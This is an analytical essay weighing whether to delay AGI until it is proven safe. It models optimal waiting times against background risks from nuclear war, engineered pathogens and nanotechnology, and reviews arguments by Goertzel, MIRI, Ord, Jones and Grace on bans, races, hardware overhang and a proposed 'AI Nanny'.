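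In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That is a good reason not to halt technology in general, but a rule against launching AGI that hasn't been proven safe would let research on farming, vaccines and most other subjects continue. Such a rule would amount to stagnation only if growth had come to depend on AGI.

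### If safety work slows down during a delay

The value of waiting comes entirely from s, the speed at which safety work reduces the transition risk. If s is zero, people should launch either at once or never, and if the background risk is also constant, they should launch at once.

If Goertzel was right that safety theory depends on experiments with early AGIs, a ban would push s, the yearly rate at which safety work cuts the risk, toward zero. Someone who thinks theory alone cuts the risk by 1% a year, with a background risk of 1% as well, should refuse to wait. Someone who thinks it cuts the risk by 10% a year should wait 8 years. Neither Goertzel nor the Institute estimated s, and there was no record of past progress from which to calculate it. But Goertzel's point is an argument only against banning all AGI research, not against delaying the launch of powerful systems.

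Even if safety research continues, it may slow down, because researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first. Or it may speed up, as more people join the field and the systems they study come to resemble AGI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which asks whether an early or late arrival of superintelligence minimizes the total risk over time, points out that safety research on today's methods is more likely to be relevant if advanced AI arrives soon. Research done 50 years before the first AGI might address the wrong kind of system.

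Safety work may also be unable to push the risk below some level. If that floor is 5%, the risk above it falls by 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 28 years, hardly different from before, but the chance of survival drops from 96% to 91%. Someone who thinks nobody can ever make AGI completely safe still has a strong reason to wait for most of the improvement.

### If success leaves other dangers in place

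The formula assumes that a successful AGI removes every other danger. If it only cuts the background risk from 1% a year to 0.5%, the remaining 0.5% is there whenever people launch and doesn't affect the best launch date. So h should include only the background risk that AGI would remove, which here is 0.5% a year. If launching AGI today carries a 20% risk and safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year, the best wait grows from 8 years to about 14. If AGI increased the background risk, for example by making nanotechnology arrive sooner without controlling it, launching would never improve humanity's chance of survival.

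If, at the extreme, AGI removes none of the other danger, the case for launching it has to rest on its other benefits. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied this situation in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). He asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. People choose how long to use it, and when they stop, they keep the level of consumption they have reached.

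How long people should run a risky AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones estimated that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. In his model, people should stop the AI when that figure reaches ten, because the growth rate is ten times the annual risk of extinction. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the value of life rises slowly, and they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a commonly used assumption under which well-being has a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year, they should never turn it on under either assumption.

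In a second model, all the risk comes at launch. If well-being has a ceiling, people should accept a risk of at most about 2% to 5% in exchange for 10% growth, and only about 3% to 7% even for infinite consumption. But if AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, they should accept between 26% and 29%, because the lives saved can be weighed directly against the lives risked. If AI brings no medical benefit, the acceptable risk shrinks toward zero as future generations count for more. With the medical benefit, it exceeds 90% in one of Jones's examples, since those generations would live longer too.

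Jones's figures don't support the claim that delay raises catastrophic risk, because AI is the only source of extinction in his models. They are relevant instead to Goertzel's complaint that people die while waiting for cures. The figures are also based on the assumption that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones noted that many people would disagree. He added that it may be best to delay AI while its risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024) extended the model for effective altruists by adding a pause for safety work. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

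### If there is more than one launch, or more than one launcher

The formula assumes that AGI launches at a single moment and is harmless before then. Real AI systems arrive in stages, and some may be dangerous before the last one exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at almost everything. In the model, both advancing to a more capable system and running the current one create danger, and a pause stops only the danger from advancing. A month's pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained prevents more danger later than running the current system adds during that month.

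Gan took the starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which supposed a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. With those figures, pausing for a month at the beginning while safety work continues as usual lowers the chance to about 72%. The benefit shrinks as the systems become more powerful, and after about 16 of the 18 months a pause does more harm than good. By then a dangerous system is already running, and new knowledge can reduce the risk only in the short time that remains. Binder's simple rule does not produce this effect, because it treats the harm from waiting as coming from outside AI.

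The best time to start a longer pause depends on what safety researchers can learn from stronger systems. If the laboratory pauses for a year at the start and moves its research computers to safety work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. If instead the productivity of safety research triples as the AI improves, and half of what people learn early becomes useless later, the best pause begins after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's guesses, because nobody has measured it. If the research achieved nothing, a pause would only add risk.

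The formula also models a single decision-maker. Binder pointed out that a government threatened with nuclear war might care more about its own survival than about humanity's, and would put the background risk closer to 1% a year than 0.1%. With safety work cutting the transition risk by 10% a year, it would launch at a 9% risk, although humanity as a whole should wait until the risk was 1%. Safety research could then do harm, because a published technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% might lead such a government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

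A rival is another reason to wait less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to AGI and, like Binder's model, assumes that more time for research makes a launch safer. In the first case above, people should wait 30 years. If a rival has a 10% chance each year of launching an AGI that is 20% likely to kill everyone, the best wait falls to between six and seven years, and the risk at launch rises from 1% to about 10%. The rival would make no difference if its AGI were always exactly as safe as one's own, so the pressure to hurry comes from believing that the rival is more careless.

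The rule also requires people to compare the transition risk with h/(h + s), but they do not know the transition risk. Anyone who fixes a launch date 30 years ahead is relying on a guess about how fast safety work will progress. Bostrom instead proposes launching early if the system keeps passing tests and waiting longer if it keeps failing them. The tests in his model can identify a clearly terrible system but cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

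## How large the other risks are

Nobody in the 2010 dispute quantified the background risk. How much humanity loses by waiting for a safe AGI depends on how dangerous other technologies have become and how much of that danger an AGI would remove.

### Nanotechnology has not arrived

Yudkowsky once expected molecular nanotechnology by about 2010 and thought events would decide humanity's fate by about 2025. Both dates have passed, and nobody has built a machine that copies itself atom by atom. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written around 2017 by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, describes four levels of nanotechnology, from chemistry and biotechnology up to fast, large-scale manufacturing with atomic precision. They expected catastrophic risks only at the fourth level, which they placed "decades in the future", and they thought all the other risks they discussed were more urgent. They wrote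 for the Foresight Institute, which has promoted nanotechnology for decades, so they had no obvious reason to make it sound remote.

Estimates of the danger from nanotechnology also fell. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, the median participant gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, the same as superintelligent AI, according to Aird's (2020) database of such estimates. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance that nanotechnology would permanently wreck civilization within a century at 0.01%.

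In *The Precipice* (2020), which contains the best-known estimates of existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord did not estimate the risk from nanotechnology separately. He grouped it with dystopian governments, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments, and gave the whole group a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120 (Aird, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). RAND's (2024) assessment of the gravest risks of the next 30 years, commissioned by the US government, covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes, but not nanotechnology.

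Anyone who opposed delaying AGI in 2010 because of the risk from nanotechnology was trying to avoid a danger that has not appeared in the 16 years since, though it still could. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, considers it plausible that somebody will find a kind of grey goo that is easy to make and hard to stop. He points out that something similar has happened twice, when life began and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen.

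### Nuclear weapons

The danger of nuclear war has probably grown since 2010. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that war between great powers in the 2020s seemed almost unthinkable, but four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he concluded that the risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. The last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, which he thought would probably lead to larger arsenals. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had also left the field.

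In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters estimated a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022, about the same as the yearly risk during the Cold War. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

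Older surveys produced higher figures. In 2005, specialists gave a nuclear attack a 20% chance within ten years, which is about 2.2% a year, and no attack came. But the question covered any attack, however small, so the lower recent figures don't show that the danger has fallen.

A nuclear war would be very unlikely to kill everyone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. The median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, but only a 0.074% chance of causing human extinction by then. The median nuclear expert's estimates were 8% and 0.55%.

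Participants who doubted that a nuclear war could cause extinction argued that it would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live in very remote places. They disagreed about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, because nobody can test the models. Ord knew of no scientifically established way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction, but he warned that the arsenals may grow.

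### Engineered pathogens

The record on pathogens is mixed. Covid may have killed more than 25 million people, and Ord thinks credible investigations are about evenly split on whether it escaped from a laboratory. He was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States spent afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous has continued much as before. But scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when experts had generally expected it to take at least a couple of years.

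Experts and superforecasters disagree far more about engineered pathogens than about nuclear weapons. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median expert on biological risk gave 1%. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the estimates were 0.8% and 3%. Only seven of these experts completed the final survey, and the organizers had recruited some of them for their interest in existential risk, so they are a poor sample of biologists.

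Many participants doubted that governments or terrorists would want a weapon they could not aim. Others replied that a group that wanted to kill everyone would not need to aim it. Most teams expected technology to enable more people to make a dangerous pathogen, and some thought making one would be easier than defending against it.

### What the estimates imply for delay

Goertzel's premise that other dangers grow has some support, although a growing risk can still be small. RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk has risen in recent years and will probably keep rising over the next decade. The risks from the natural hazards it studied are level or falling, while human activity is raising the others, including the risk from AI.

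If we assume that the risk is the same every year, a probability P of disaster within 100 years means a yearly rate of −ln(1 − P)/100. For a forecast that ends in 2100, the number of years remaining replaces the 100.

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2120 at 1 in 6, or about 0.18% a year. Unaligned AI is the largest source, at 1 in 10. He puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, unforeseen human-made dangers at another 1 in 30, and nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each. All the risks other than AI, including a category that covers nanotechnology, add up to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year. These estimates include a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers, so his figures for extinction alone would be lower.

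The table compares these figures with the 2008 survey and the 2022 tournament. The last column shows the best length of delay, assuming that an AGI launched today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, that safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year, and that a successful AGI would remove all the listed dangers.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Chance | Yearly rate | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
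| Participants at the 2008 conference | Extinction by 2100 from nanotechnology, pandemics or nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.09% | 31 years |
| The same people | Extinction by 2100 from pandemics or nuclear weapons | 3% | 0.03% | 41 years |
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 from anything except AI | 9% | 0.09% | 31 years |
| Tournament experts (2022) | Extinction by 2100 from pathogens or nuclear weapons | 1.6% | 0.02% | 46 years |
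| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | Extinction by 2100 from pathogens or nuclear weapons | 0.09% | 0.001% | 75 years |

The totals are rough because they add medians from separate questions. Nanotechnology made up nearly two-thirds of the danger in the first row, so the part of the case for speed that rested on it has mostly gone. None of these estimates comes near a background risk of 1% a year. The most pessimistic overall forecast in Aird's database is the astronomer Martin Rees's view in 2003 that civilization had at best an even chance of surviving the century. That works out to about 0.7% a year, including the danger from AI.

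On Ord's figures, people should immediately launch an AGI that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe only if a year of safety work would reduce that chance by less than about 0.4% of its current value. Goertzel may have thought that safety work without experiments was that slow.

The case for speed is stronger for people who want to avoid all large catastrophes, not only extinction. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts with the institute. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Nuclear weapons and pathogens together have about a 0.08% chance each year of killing a tenth of humanity, roughly 70 times their chance of causing extinction.

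If we take the superforecasters' estimates for AI as the transition risk, delay lowers the total risk of extinction as long as safety work cuts the transition risk by more than about 0.3% a year. For disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, the threshold is about 3.5% a year. The superforecasters' estimates allow for the possibility that nobody builds AGI, so the risk from an actual launch would be higher and both thresholds lower.

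Comparing the yearly chance of a terrible war with the chance that AGI kills everyone can make delay look worse than it is.

### How far to trust the numbers

Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts his non-AI risk anywhere from 0.03% to 0.27% a year. Aird was surprised that Ord thought he could be even that precise.

The tournament gives little reason for confidence either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds in four months of argument, although the organizers paid them for persuading others. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so the forecasts may partly reflect temperament. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, their estimates were about a million times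 lower if they gave odds instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, but a critic replied that this left open how much weaker.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions resolved by mid-2025. That doesn't show which group is right about 2100. Participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so their estimates of AI risk are out of date.

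The largest estimates are also suspect for a statistical reason. If people estimate twenty dangers with random errors, the one they rank highest is likely to be one they overestimated. titotal (2026) modeled this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* and found that it could inflate the top estimate enormously. titotal is not an expert on these risks and warned that the true factor could be far larger or smaller. Correcting for the effect would not obviously favor speed, because it could lower the estimates both for AI, which tops Ord's list and the superforecasters' list for extinction, and for engineered pathogens, which are close behind AI on Ord's.

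### Whether AGI would reduce these risks

Only the dangers that AGI would remove count against waiting. The argument is strongest for pathogens. An AGI could design vaccines and treatments faster than people can, and look for early signs of an outbreak. Ord is excited about two protective technologies. One sequences all the DNA and RNA in a sample of sewage or airport air. A new pathogen would show up as an unfamiliar sequence that becomes exponentially more common, perhaps before anyone felt ill. The other is cleaner air in shared buildings, using better filters and ultraviolet light that kills germs. Both work against unknown pathogens and don't help attackers.

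Defending against pandemics doesn't require an AGI. Scientists developed the Covid vaccines without one, and the main obstacle to cleaner air is paying for the equipment. An AGI would speed up the science, but people would still have to build and install what it designed.

Goertzel's "AGI Nanny" would also reduce the danger by watching for people who make weapons. Peterson and colleagues explain why such monitoring might take something like an AGI. Satellites can spot a nuclear weapons program, but a few people in a small laboratory can make a pathogen, and preventing that would take roughly as much monitoring as a surveillance state does. They preferred a decentralized network of automatic monitors that would reveal information to humans only when something met criteria agreed in advance. A government might prefer to keep the information for itself. A Nanny in the wrong hands would then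 replace the danger from weapons with the danger of a permanent dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

It is hardest to see how AGI would prevent nuclear war. The warheads already exist, as do the disputes between the countries that own them. An AGI might advise leaders during a crisis or help verify a treaty, but a rival might also strike first for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. Some people worry that new technology will reveal where missile submarines are hiding, but the median participant in Williams and colleagues' survey did not think this would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

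People can also reduce nuclear risk without AGI. The median expert in the same survey thought that six policies together would halve it. The two most popular were a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis, and a review by each nuclear state of how it might launch a weapon by accident. The median expert gave each of these only a 15% chance of adoption, rising to 25% for the network and 30% for the reviews if somebody spent $500 million on promoting them. Spending that money seems a less reckless way to lower the background risk than launching an unproven AGI.

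### Whether AI helps attackers first

The argument for speed assumes that AI will protect people. Computer security is a useful test of this, because attackers and defenders can use the same AI to look for software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, but if that share has held steady, the number they exploit has also more than doubled.

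Defenders have found it much easier to discover software flaws than to fix them. VulnCheck reviewed a public list of flaws that the AI company Anthropic had found with AI. It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026).

Peterson and colleagues had described the same difficulty years earlier. They wrote that most techniques for building secure computers had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world had built a multi-trillion-dollar software industry on insecure foundations and found it very hard to change. A more capable AI could find flaws and write the repairs, but someone would still have to test and install those repairs on hospital computers and power grids. An attacker needs only one machine that nobody has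 updated.

The evidence on biology is less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence that those models could not turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, but it provides little evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026.

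Written tests had suggested greater danger than the laboratory trial did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median forecast among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, their forecast implies that AI had made such an epidemic five times as likely. But they were guessing at the link between a test score and an epidemic, and the laboratory trial suggests that the link is weaker than they thought, at least for novices.

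Developers have since become more cautious about their own models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

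### When AI causes the danger it is meant to cure

The evidence on biology and software raises a serious objection to the argument for speed. Goertzel treated nanotechnology and engineered pathogens as dangers that grow on their own while AGI is delayed. If AI short of AGI is making them grow, then slowing AI would also slow the growth of the dangers that AGI is supposed to remove.

Nielsen expects that if science continues under existing institutions, somebody will eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method that lets a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks superintelligent AI would greatly speed up the discovery. If not for such AI, he would probably leave the problem to future generations. An obedient AI would not solve the problem, because people who wanted to cause a catastrophe could give it orders too.

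If AI progress made engineered pandemics five times as dangerous, the same increase the experts predicted for smaller epidemics, Ord's estimate of the risk from everything except AI would rise from 0.09% to about 0.23% a year. The best wait in the table would then fall from 31 years to 22. The higher risk would be a reason to hurry only after the increase had happened. If people stopped AI progress before then, the risk would stay at 0.09% and the best wait would still be 31 years.

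The effect of a delay on total risk therefore depends heavily on what people delay. If they forbid only the launch of AGI, companies can keep improving and selling narrow systems, and the background risk may rise during the wait. A broader pause would prevent that, but it would also hold back AI that helps to develop vaccines and repair software. Goertzel's argument works better against a ban on only the launch of AGI, which is closer to what the Singularity Institute's supporters were asking for in 2010.

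Even a broad pause would not undo the increase so far, because people already have the models that caused it. Safeguards could still reduce the danger from those models. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought that if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic would be 1.25%. They expected it to fall to 0.4% if companies kept their most advanced models private and hard to misuse, and governments required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

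## What a demand for proof would do in practice

Whether a demand for proof would hold back a beneficial AGI depends on who obeys it, though the case against delay assumes that it would. If nobody obeyed, AGI would arrive when it would have anyway. If only careful developers obeyed, AGI might arrive almost as early but be built by less careful ones. People would face a long wait, and the background risk that comes with it, only if nearly everybody obeyed.

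### Bans before and after an "AGI Sputnik"

Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were very unlikely to ban AGI. They considered the question separately before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, their term for an achievement that would convince politicians and the public that useful human-level AGI was on its way.

Before such a moment, they argued, nobody could say what to ban. A search engine that understands ordinary sentences, a call-center chatbot and a house-cleaning robot are all useful and nearly always harmless, but any of them could be a step toward AGI. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for identifying such steps and reached no definite conclusion. Enforcement would also be absurd, because an inspector would have to stop a hedge fund's programmer from replacing an approved statistical method with a better learning algorithm. And if one country did slow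 down, others would probably speed up to take advantage.

Goertzel and Pitt thought that after an AGI Sputnik, the benefits would be too obvious to give up, and diplomats would negotiate slowly while the technology advanced quickly. The one exception they allowed was if the breakthrough turned out to be partly an illusion and progress stalled, which might give countries time to agree on treaties like those that limit nuclear weapons. But they thought an AGI project would be much easier to hide than a nuclear test, which other countries can detect from far away.

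They also claimed that a ban could be worse than no ban if some countries broke it. Research would move from the countries that kept the agreement to "rogue nations". AGI would arrive somewhat later, but its builders would be less likely to care about ethics. In the terms used earlier, people would be exposed to the background risk for longer and then face a higher transition risk.

As they predicted, no government has banned AGI research. Their point about hiding is weaker now than it was in 2012, when an AGI project could be a few programmers with ordinary computers. Companies now train the leading models in enormous data centers, on chips that very few factories can make, so inspectors would have something to look for.

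Goertzel and Pitt could think of hardly any advanced economy that had slowed a vaguely defined, widely useful technology because of speculative risks. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Most of them are easier to define than AGI and belong to a single industry, so they don't quite answer the challenge, but they do show that a valuable technology isn't necessarily inevitable. Many countries restrain the genetic modification of humans without an explicit agreement among themselves, and China imprisoned a scientist who used gene editing on babies.

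One of Grace's examples also supports Goertzel's argument, because it shows that regulators can enforce too much caution for decades. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, an infection that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

### Who would stop

Without a law, a demand for proof binds only the people who accept it. Suppose three careful teams and one careless team each have the same chance of building AGI first, and that AGI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone if a careful team built it and 60% if the careless team did. The overall risk is 30%. If the careful teams stop to look for a proof and the careless one carries on, the risk is 60%. The careful teams could bring it back to 30% only if their research halved the risk from the careless team's AGI.

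The Singularity Institute, however, did not plan to leave AI development to careless builders. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, addressed to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Muehlhauser (2012) conceded that Friendly AI was very hard and might turn out to be even harder. But he thought not trying would be even worse, because somebody would then almost certainly build an unfriendly AI. He also agreed with Goertzel that success would protect people from the other existential dangers.

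So the Institute planned to compete at a disadvantage. In a 2013 LessWrong post that also questioned whether the Institute's friendliness proof would be correct, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala doubted that it could reach AGI first. They wrote that the Institute was almost alone in working on friendliness theory but had no comparable lead in building anything, so a team willing to use imperfect shortcuts would get to AGI before it. They wanted the Institute to work on imperfect safety measures for the imperfect AGIs that people would actually build.

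Muehlhauser accepted much of this. In an October 2013 discussion, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". But he compared a safe AGI to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from the start because they need guarantees about what it will do. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. He had never had much hope of handing safety results to an arbitrary AGI project that was about to destroy the world, because its builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start.

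Two critics in the room disagreed. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought that the more technical safety work people do, the later in the process they can add safety. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous if nobody could understand exactly what some of its parts were doing.

If Yudkowsky was right, careful teams can't lower the risk by publishing their research, and a norm that binds only them does harm unless they finish first. If Steinhardt was right, they can help even if they don't finish first. Companies have since built powerful AI using machine learning, with no theory of friendliness, so this disagreement now matters far more than whether MIRI could have finished first.

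Grace examines the same problem with some simple games. In her version of an arms race, two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Both should build, whatever the other does. She then supposes that building anything also carries a 50% chance of destroying everyone, which costs each player 10. The expected results are:

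| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. With these payoffs, this holds whenever the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, each player should build whatever the other does, and above 90%, neither should build even if the other does. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who disagree about the danger of AGI also disagree about whether there is a race. A rival is a reason to hurry if you think AGI would probably be fine, but not a reason to start your own project if you think AGI is almost certainly fatal.

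In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, an unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts no effort into safety, and a player who works only on safety has no chance of finishing first. That player should still work only on safety, because half of the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. Grace admits that the model is crude and sensitive to its assumptions.

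### Building early, while computers are slow

Goertzel and Pitt also gave a reason they called "somewhat ironic" for building AGI soon: it would keep development gradual. The same ideas would take longer to turn into a working AGI in 2012 than ten years later, because hardware, programming languages and algorithms keep improving. They thought practical work in 2012 was too slow to get ahead of ethical theory. If serious work began only when the tools were much better, people unconcerned with ethics might rush ahead by brute force. This danger is usually called overhang, a stock of unused hardware or knowledge that makes later progress sudden.

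Suppose an AGI program needs 100 units of computing power to think as fast as a person, the best computer supplies 1 unit, and computers double in power every two years. If somebody writes the program today, it will start at a hundredth of human speed and reach human speed in about 13 years, during which people can study it. If a ban delays the program for 20 years while computers keep improving, the best computer will supply about 1,000 units, and the program will think ten times as fast as a person on its first day.

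But this happens only if hardware keeps improving during the ban. If the ban freezes hardware too, people will still have 13 years of warning when it ends. If hardware improves at half its usual pace, the best computer will supply 32 units after 20 years, and once the old pace resumes people will have about three years of warning. A real ban would probably fall in this range, since chip makers now design many of their best products for AI and would sell fewer of them during a pause.

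In a 2022 essay that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky similarly concluded that if the most powerful companies and governments refrain from building AGI, weaker ones will catch up unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. He and Goertzel could agree that stopping only AGI projects is a bad idea.

Early work also has a drawback that Goertzel and Pitt passed over in this part of their argument, because rivals learn from it. They favored open-source development, although they knew that a malicious group could copy the code. Early successes also attract money. Grace wrote that an early start would help if the money available for hardware grew at a fixed rate whatever happened. Pushing ahead now would then slow progress later, so AGI would arrive on about the same date, but people would have longer to learn from systems that resemble it. If success brought in new money, AGI would arrive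 sooner. She thought the arguments for safety through speed could go either way.

Goertzel and Pitt wrote for the OpenCog project, but large neural networks used up the overhang, at a time when developers could afford enormous computers to train them. Their argument also depended on when they made it, because it assumed that AGI progress was too slow to outrun ethical theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 and that developers must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. Someone who accepted Goertzel and Pitt's reasoning in 2012 could call for the same slowdown today, on the same grounds.

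### The AGI Nanny

Goertzel (2011) was willing to consider a very long delay in creating superintelligence if something protected people in the meantime. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* describes an AGI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance systems and in control of a great many robots. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. It would not rapidly increase its own intelligence, and within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. People would use the time to learn how to create the kind of superintelligence they wanted.

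He gave five premises:

- Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
- As technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
- Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
- A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would predictably lead to a good superintelligent future.
- Permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable.

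He called the last of these a value judgment and the others likely but uncertain.

This is close to what Goertzel's opponents wanted, since the Nanny would forbid advanced AGI until people understood how to make it safe. He expected human bans to fail, but the Nanny could enforce one. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a 2012 journal article, even discusses a Nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever. In the 2011 essay he wrote that the idea of a Nanny irritated him, that he hated bosses and wanted the Singularity "yesterday", and that he had come round to the Nanny only gradually. He replied "Oops" to the objection that people might notice a fatal flaw just after switching it on.

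The obvious difficulty is that somebody must launch the Nanny without a proof of safety and give it control of the world. According to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had heard a stronger version of this argument and found it wholly implausible, because the Nanny would not rewrite itself a million times and so nobody would have to prove that its goals could survive that. He was right that this removes one of Yudkowsky's problems, but somebody would still have to specify the goals. The Nanny is supposed to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and to stay open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its instructions. Goertzel admitted that it might also misunderstand the instruction to stay open to that suggestion.

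He also expected the Nanny to keep its goals for two centuries, because a system designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. The Institute had said the same about Friendly AI. The following year he told Muehlhauser that a superintelligence would very probably abandon a goal such as calculating the digits of pi. His two positions are compatible if only "stupid" goals are unstable, or if goals become unstable only in systems far more intelligent than the Nanny, but he needed an argument for one or the other.

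Suppose the Nanny has a 10% chance of ending in extinction, cuts the background risk to 0.01% a year for 200 years, and is followed by a safe superintelligence. The total risk is then about 12%. In the earlier example, where a 20% danger shrinks by a tenth each year, launching at the best time gave a total risk of about 4% if the background risk was 0.1% a year and 16% if it was 1%. Of these two cases, the Nanny is better only when the background risk is 1%, and even then it might be worth spending some years making the Nanny safer first.

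### Who should have to prove what

At the end of his 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, Goertzel remarked that in modern democracies a rough intuition is often enough to start even a large project, while getting someone else's work banned takes a "thoroughly ironclad logical argument" or a great deal of public hysteria. He acknowledged that Muehlhauser had not said he wanted AGI work halted.

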